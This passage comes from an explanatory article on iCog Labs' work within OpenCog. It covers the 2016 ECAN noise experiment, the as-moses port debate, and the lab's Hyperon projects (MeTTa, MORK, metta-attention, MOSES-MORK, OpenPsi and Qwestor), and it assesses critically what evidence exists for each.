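Each cycle consisted of five PLN inference steps and one round of ECAN updates. The authors counted how many cycles PLN needed to reach the right truth values for the four people, and averaged the counts over 100 runs.

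#### Results and limits

With ECAN, the number of cycles was somewhat erratic but stayed within about the same range as noise increased beyond a very small amount. Without ECAN, PLN failed to find the right conclusions at any appreciable noise level. It would have found them eventually, but there were so many possible inferences that this would have taken a huge amount of time.

This result is the best experimental evidence for cognitive synergy in the three papers. The authors had stated in 2014 that ECAN should help when there were many irrelevant facts, and the later experiment could have proved them wrong. It also found a large difference.

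But they had altered the problem to create a case where ECAN should help, and they adjusted ECAN while working on that same problem. They chose the limit of 30 Atoms and the surprise formula by hand. Testing the same settings on a second problem would have shown whether these choices work more generally.

The kind of noise probably also made the task easier. All the random smokers had the same low strength for smoking. As their number grew, the average would have moved closer to 0.2, and statements about them would have become less surprising. Anna and Edward would still have stood out. Irrelevant facts in a real collection of knowledge are much more varied, and some are very surprising. A system that follows surprise could spend a lot of time on an unusual fact unrelated to the question.

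The comparison without ECAN was also fairly weak. In 2014, PLN had solved the original problem by working backward from the question of who had cancer. In 2016 it worked forward, with no question to direct it, so it could much more easily end up reasoning about irrelevant people. Backward reasoning might have coped with the noise quite well without ECAN, because a search that starts from Anna is unlikely to reach strangers. The authors didn't report such a test. They also didn't test the surprise score and the spreading of STI separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

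Running time could still grow when the number of cycles stays steady, because each cycle may take longer if ECAN has more Atoms to update. This probably matters little for a small example but could matter a great deal in an AtomSpace with millions of Atoms.

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that they had used a toy problem. They said the same synergy would be critical in large and complex problems, but that confirming this would take more work and might show that ECAN needed further changes. They were already trying to use the method to help a system stay on topic in conversation, which would be a considerably harder test.

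### Other papers

iCog's part in other OpenCog papers is harder to establish. AGI-15's *Schedule*, the programme of the 2015 conference, includes the gene-expression paper as a talk and another paper with Belayneh as a poster. In the second one, Lian, Solomon and colleagues, in *From specialized syntax to general logic*, describe a system that converts English sentences into logical expressions for a reasoner such as PLN, with comparatives as the special case. "A crow is bigger than a sparrow" and "A sparrow is smaller than a crow", for instance, have different wording but should support the same conclusions. Belayneh was in Hong Kong by then. The conference programme doesn't give employers, so it can't settle whether Rodas Solomon, another co-author, worked at iCog Labs.

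Similarly, the 2023 overview of OpenCog Hyperon can't be counted as work by iCog Labs just because Hedra Seid is one of its 14 authors. Goertzel and colleagues give affiliations only for Goertzel. They also warn that the author list is not a list of Hyperon's creators, since some authors were peripheral to the project and some major contributors didn't work on the text.

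## What code came out of iCog Labs, and what became of it?

On its *About us* page, iCog Labs describes its staff as "core contributors" to OpenCog. This is hard to check for the original code, OpenCog Classic, because developers in several cities worked on the same components and some programmers moved between teams. The best-documented contribution is to a project that tried to move MOSES into the AtomSpace. OpenCog still considers that project immature. iCog's later work for Hyperon is much easier to identify because the company publishes it under its own name.

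### Moving MOSES into the AtomSpace

The original MOSES keeps its candidate programs in its own data structures, where PLN and the pattern miner can't examine them. Goertzel (2018), in *Atomspace-MOSES*, a discussion on OpenCog's mailing list, proposed giving each deme its own AtomSpace. He suggested splitting the work between a team in St Petersburg and "Kasim and Yidne's team in Addis Ababa". Kasim Ebrahim and Yidnekachew Wondimu's team was almost certainly iCog Labs, although Goertzel didn't name the company. The new version came to be called as-moses.

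Yidnekachew had already started on Reduct, the part of MOSES that simplifies programs. By February 2018 he had one rule working in the AtomSpace. It covered involution, where an operation cancels itself out when applied twice, so it could turn "not not y" into "y". Nil Geisweiller, who was working with him, had suggested writing a rule for each algebraic property instead of each operator. The involution rule could then also turn "−(−y)" into "y". The old simplifier had about 90 rules, so this approach could save a lot of work. Until then, Yidnekachew had spent most of his effort learning to modify the pattern matcher and the Unified Rule Engine.

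Linas Vepstas, who maintains the AtomSpace, was sceptical. He could see no sign of this work on GitHub and urged the team not to develop it in private. Goertzel replied with a link to Yidnekachew's own copy of the code. Vepstas also thought the team had misjudged which part was difficult. Reduct looks complicated, but the main bottleneck in MOSES is scoring the programs, and Looks and Geisweiller had put a huge amount of work into making that fast. Goertzel accepted that programs would run more slowly in the AtomSpace, but he expected the new version to help mostly where scoring was slow for other reasons, such as processing a lot of outside data.

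They also disagreed about the purpose of the change. Goertzel wanted to use PLN and pattern mining to find out which parts tend to occur together in good programs. He called this a return to the roots of MOSES. Vepstas answered that the developers had abandoned the original approach for a reason, and that the system had become faster and more robust as a result. He argued that a vote among 1,000 simple programs is usually more accurate than a vote among ten highly evolved ones. Goertzel agreed for questions such as whether a patient has cancer, but thought voting was harder to use for steering a robot, because one program may misinterpret why another moved the robot to its current position.

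The port later got beyond one rule, but three parts still needed conversion before as-moses could run from beginning to end on AtomSpace programs: simplification, the storage of candidates, and the construction of "knobs" around an exemplar. Ebrahim had begun work on simplification in his own branch of the code.

The size of as-moses shows little about how much the Addis Ababa team wrote. One copy of the project has 16,583 commits, or recorded changes, but many of these must come from the older MOSES code. OpenCog's README for as-moses still lists Looks as one of the primary authors.

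### Attention, visualisation and genomics

It is even less clear who wrote the attention code. ECAN is older than iCog, so the lab can't have created it. *Attention Allocation*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source software, dates the separate C++ repository to August 2019 and its last change to September 2023. iCog programmers may have worked on this code, but no particular part can be confidently credited to them.

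In his 2014 email, Goertzel described data visualisation as part of iCog's OpenCog research. What the lab built is uncertain, and OpenCog probably doesn't use it any more. In October 2017, the AtomSpace Explorer became the preferred viewer in OpenCog's *External Tools*, a collection of programs for viewing and monitoring the AtomSpace, and earlier attempts went into a folder for obsolete code. A developer with the username "sshermz", who has no known connection with iCog, added the first version of the Explorer that month.

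OpenCog's genomics code, *agi-bio*, dates from January 2015. It adds types of Atoms for genes and molecules and includes scripts that import biological databases and MOSES programs so that PLN can reason about them. In an early README, "Nil" and "Eddie" discuss where to put the parts they had added. They are presumably Nil Geisweiller and Eddie Monroe, who co-wrote the gene-expression paper but were not from iCog. Yilma and Dastaw, the paper's iCog authors, may have written other parts, but the README doesn't name them.

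This code outlasted many of OpenCog's experiments. OpenCog's later README, *AGI-Bio*, explains that the bioinformatics project MOZI.AI used and extended it to build services for SingularityNET. iCog still works in the same field. Its home page, *Building Beneficial AGI for humanity*, lists Rejuve.Bio, a longevity research platform that combines biological knowledge graphs with neural and symbolic AI.

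### Amharic and the robot Sophia

By August 2014, one iCog developer had begun adapting some of OpenCog's language tools from English to Amharic, according to Goertzel's email. That summer, a student intern at iCog wrote Amharic text-to-speech software. Goertzel called it the first of its kind, but *Artificial Intelligence Ignites in Ethiopia* credits another company, EthioCloud, with the first such software.

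There is no good evidence that iCog finished either project. Adapting the language tools would have been a lot of work for one person. Link Grammar needs a dictionary describing how each word can connect to others, and a single Amharic verb can express what takes several words in English. The README for OpenCog's main code repository describes its parser as working for "English, Russian, other languages" and doesn't mention Amharic.

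When Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong, visited Ethiopia in the summer of 2018, Africanews' *Sophia the AI robot says Ethiopia is a special country* (2018) reported that iCog had programmed it to speak Amharic. This doesn't mean the earlier port had succeeded, because a robot can recite prepared sentences without analysing their grammar. The intern's software may have helped, but the article doesn't mention it.

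Getnet told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that iCog had worked with Hanson Robotics for four years and had built Sophia's emotional expression and "an engine called cognitive engine". He made a similar claim about emotions and expressions in Africanews' *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) giant* (2018). Goertzel's email supports the basic point, since Hanson Robotics was already a customer in 2014. But Getnet was promoting his company, and neither article explains what the cognitive engine did. (The second article also calls Sophia the world's first humanoid robot, which is wrong by several decades.)

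It is also unclear how much of this software was OpenCog. The main repository included OpenPsi and a chatbot called Ghost, which could use visual information and control a robot's movements. OpenCog's GitHub page also lists code written for Sophia and another Hanson robot, Eva. Getnet may have meant OpenPsi when he talked about emotions, but programmers can also script facial expressions directly. People who had left Addis Ababa or had never worked there may have done some of the robot work.

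### Why the project split

OpenCog has abandoned most of these components. According to its README, the main repository is obsolete as of 2021, with failing tests and some code that no longer compiles. Vepstas (2023), in *OpenCog.org website*, proposed dividing the project under four names: Classic for abandoned code, AtomSpace for the part he still maintained, Hyperon for the new system, and Incubator for unfinished experiments.

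OpenCog's GitHub page uses a similar division but calls the abandoned parts "fossils". These include PLN, the Unified Rule Engine, the attention code, Ghost, RelEx, RelEx2Logic and the original MOSES. The Incubator section lists as-moses and agi-bio among projects that are promising but "haven't taken off yet".

According to the page, work on the fossils stopped because they "turned out to be unworkable", though they had validated some design ideas and were "educational and fun". The page doesn't explain what was wrong with each one. Lack of money was probably also a factor, since the page asks for volunteers on the grounds that commercial work doesn't cover the project's costs.

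In a 2020 exchange with Curtis Faith, *Hyperon brainstorming documents*, Goertzel wrote that his group was rethinking OpenCog from the ground up but had not decided whether to rewrite all the code. By 2023 the group had chosen a mostly new system, citing scalability, usability and mathematical elegance, but kept the same core theories of how a mind works.

Vepstas kept the AtomSpace and stopped work on most of the reasoning and learning programs that used it. Goertzel's group replaced the AtomSpace and is rebuilding those programs. Hyperon could fix the problem if the original programs failed because the old software was slow and awkward, but if the methods are at fault, the new versions will probably fail in the same way. The 2016 noise experiment gives a little reason for optimism about ECAN.

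### MeTTa and MORK

Hyperon needed a new programming language as well as a new AtomSpace. OpenCog Classic's language was Atomese, and in 2021 Goertzel told Vepstas on the *AGI Discussion Forum* that his group was working out what "Atomese 2" should be. The result was MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. OpenCog's README for the main Hyperon code, *hyperon-experimental*, describes Hyperon as "pre-alpha", meaning it is still at an early experimental stage.

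A short MeTTa program can repeat the earlier inference about sparrows:

```
(isa sparrow bird)
(isa bird animal)
!(match &self (, (isa $x $y) (isa $y $z)) (isa $x $z))
```

The first two lines store facts. The third looks for an X that is a Y, where Y is also a Z, and returns "(isa sparrow animal)". MeTTa also stores a program's rules as Atoms, so one program can search and change another much as it searches facts. This is especially convenient for MOSES, which works by modifying programs.

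Running such searches on a large graph takes a lot of computing power. MORK is meant to make them much faster. Hyperon's *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)* describes it as a processing engine that works in a computer's main memory. Its README, *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel*, claims that MORK could speed up important uses "by thousands to millions of times". That figure is a hope for the design and does not come from measuring iCog's programs.

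Developers can also run MeTTa through PeTTa, which translates it into Prolog, an older logic programming language. In *MeTTa language transpiler*, Hammer reports using PeTTa for mobile robots and connecting it to neural networks and MORK.

### ECAN in MeTTa

The clearest example of working code from iCog's Hyperon projects is metta-attention, a rewrite of ECAN that runs on PeTTa. Its README, iCog Labs' *Economic Attention Networks (ECAN)*, has instructions for running the tests and a larger experiment. One test covers the part that creates Hebbian links. Its filename includes "c++-test", so the developers may be checking the new code against the old code's behaviour.

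The README also says that Hebbian links should record when the use of one Atom seems to have helped cause the use of another, not just which Atoms are active together. If using "nest" often leads OpenCog to use "egg", the "egg" Atom may benefit from giving "nest" some of its currency, because this makes "nest", and in turn "egg", more likely to be used. Learning such relationships is harder than counting which Atoms appear together, since two Atoms may both be active because of a third.

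For the experiment, a script converts data from WordNet and ConceptNet into MeTTa. WordNet is a database of English words grouped by meaning, and ConceptNet is a graph of everyday knowledge, such as what objects are for and where people find them. These facts could be a harder test for ECAN than the random smokers used in 2016.

The README has no results or criteria for success. It also has no benchmark against the C++ version for speed, memory use or the quality of the Atoms ECAN selects. The project is more than a design document because it has tests, but they don't show that the rewrite is an improvement.

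### Two new versions of MOSES

iCog has two separate MOSES projects for Hyperon. The first, metta-moses, reimplements the algorithm from as-moses in MeTTa. iCog Labs' *MOSES*, its README, explains how to install MeTTa but doesn't give any results or specify how much of the algorithm is finished. It mentions several commercial uses of MOSES in medicine and finance, but this passage comes almost word for word from the older README and refers to the original software.

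The second project is a larger redesign for MORK. iCog Labs' *MOSES-MORK* describes how one graph could hold the evolving programs, the changes made to them and the lessons learned from them. The redesign takes up Goertzel's 2018 idea of studying which parts of programs work well together.

In the new design, each program is a graph whose end points are basic tests or inputs. Programs can share parts, so if many of them contain "x and y", the graph needs only one copy. Local rewrites then put programs into a standard form called Elegant Normal Form. For instance, "x and (y and x)" becomes "x and y", so MOSES doesn't treat the two as different candidates. A second version of this form preserves groups of parts that proved useful together during learning, because ordinary simplification could break them up.

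MOSES-MORK makes new candidates partly by crossover, where a "mask" determines which parts come from each parent, and partly by small mutations. To combine and analyse all these changes in one consistent way, the design describes them using quantales, mathematical structures with one rule for combining steps and another for merging alternatives. With probabilities, for example, multiplication can combine two steps, and taking the larger value can choose between alternatives.

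The most important difference is how the system learns from good programs. It uses a factor graph, which records how choices depend on each other. Suppose that MOSES has found ten good programs, each of which uses either "and" or "or" and may negate its second input:

| | Second input negated | Not negated |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "and" | 4 | 1 |
| Uses "or" | 1 | 4 |

Each choice on its own is evenly split, because five programs use "and" and five negate the input. If MOSES sampled the two choices independently, only half of its new programs would have one of the two common combinations. A factor that stores the whole table raises this to 80 percent.

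Belief propagation carries this information through longer chains of choices. Suppose 90 percent of good programs with negation also include a third input, z, compared with 20 percent of those without negation. If the system has chosen "and", negation has a probability of 0.8. Assuming "and" affects z only through negation, the probability of including z is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Each choice needs information only from its neighbours in the factor graph, so the system doesn't have to list every possible program. The calculation is exact if the graph has no loops but usually approximate if it does, and real programs could easily produce loops.

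According to the README, the time each step takes depends only on the affected part of the graph. That would help with very large populations, but the listed rewrites don't include scoring the new programs. MOSES still has to run each candidate on the data, so Vepstas's objection about the main bottleneck also applies to this design.

MOSES-MORK is best regarded as a design with some code under development. The repository has three contributors and no formal releases. According to its README, rewrites for the main operations are available, but the file includes no results or instructions for running them. Neither MOSES README has a benchmark against the C++ original, so it is unclear whether either version learns better programs or runs faster.

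### OpenPsi, the pattern miner and Qwestor

iCog is also rewriting OpenPsi for Hyperon. The Classic README described OpenPsi as a "mashup" of a general system for choosing actions and a model of human psychological states, and the developers wanted to separate the two. A rewrite is a good opportunity to do this, but the evidence for a working version covers only part of the system. Yosef Zewdu's project page, written by a contributor, reports a functional port of demand modelling, the part that represents an agent's needs. It doesn't report a test of an agent that uses these needs to choose its actions, or a comparison with Classic. The page also expands OpenPsi as "Open Probabilistic Syllogistic Inference", although the name comes from Dörner's Psi theory, so it is a better source for what Zewdu worked on than for the theory.

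Less information is available about the Hyperon Pattern Miner. iCog's home page describes the miner's purpose as turning the structures it finds into reusable knowledge, but doesn't specify how much of it works or give test results. The C++ miner, which is still available, would be a natural comparison. Ecosyste.ms' *Miner* records a change to it as recently as September 2025.

PLN appears in Qwestor, a research assistant that iCog lists as a product in active development. The home page describes a system that can plan, find evidence, remember information and use other software, and calls its method "PLN-RAG". In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Adding PLN could let the assistant combine statements from several documents and estimate how well they support a conclusion.

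This would be a more practical use of PLN than the small examples in the early papers, but it would still depend on converting text into logic without errors. iCog's description of Qwestor is a product announcement, with no published test of whether PLN makes the answers more accurate than those from retrieval and a language model alone.
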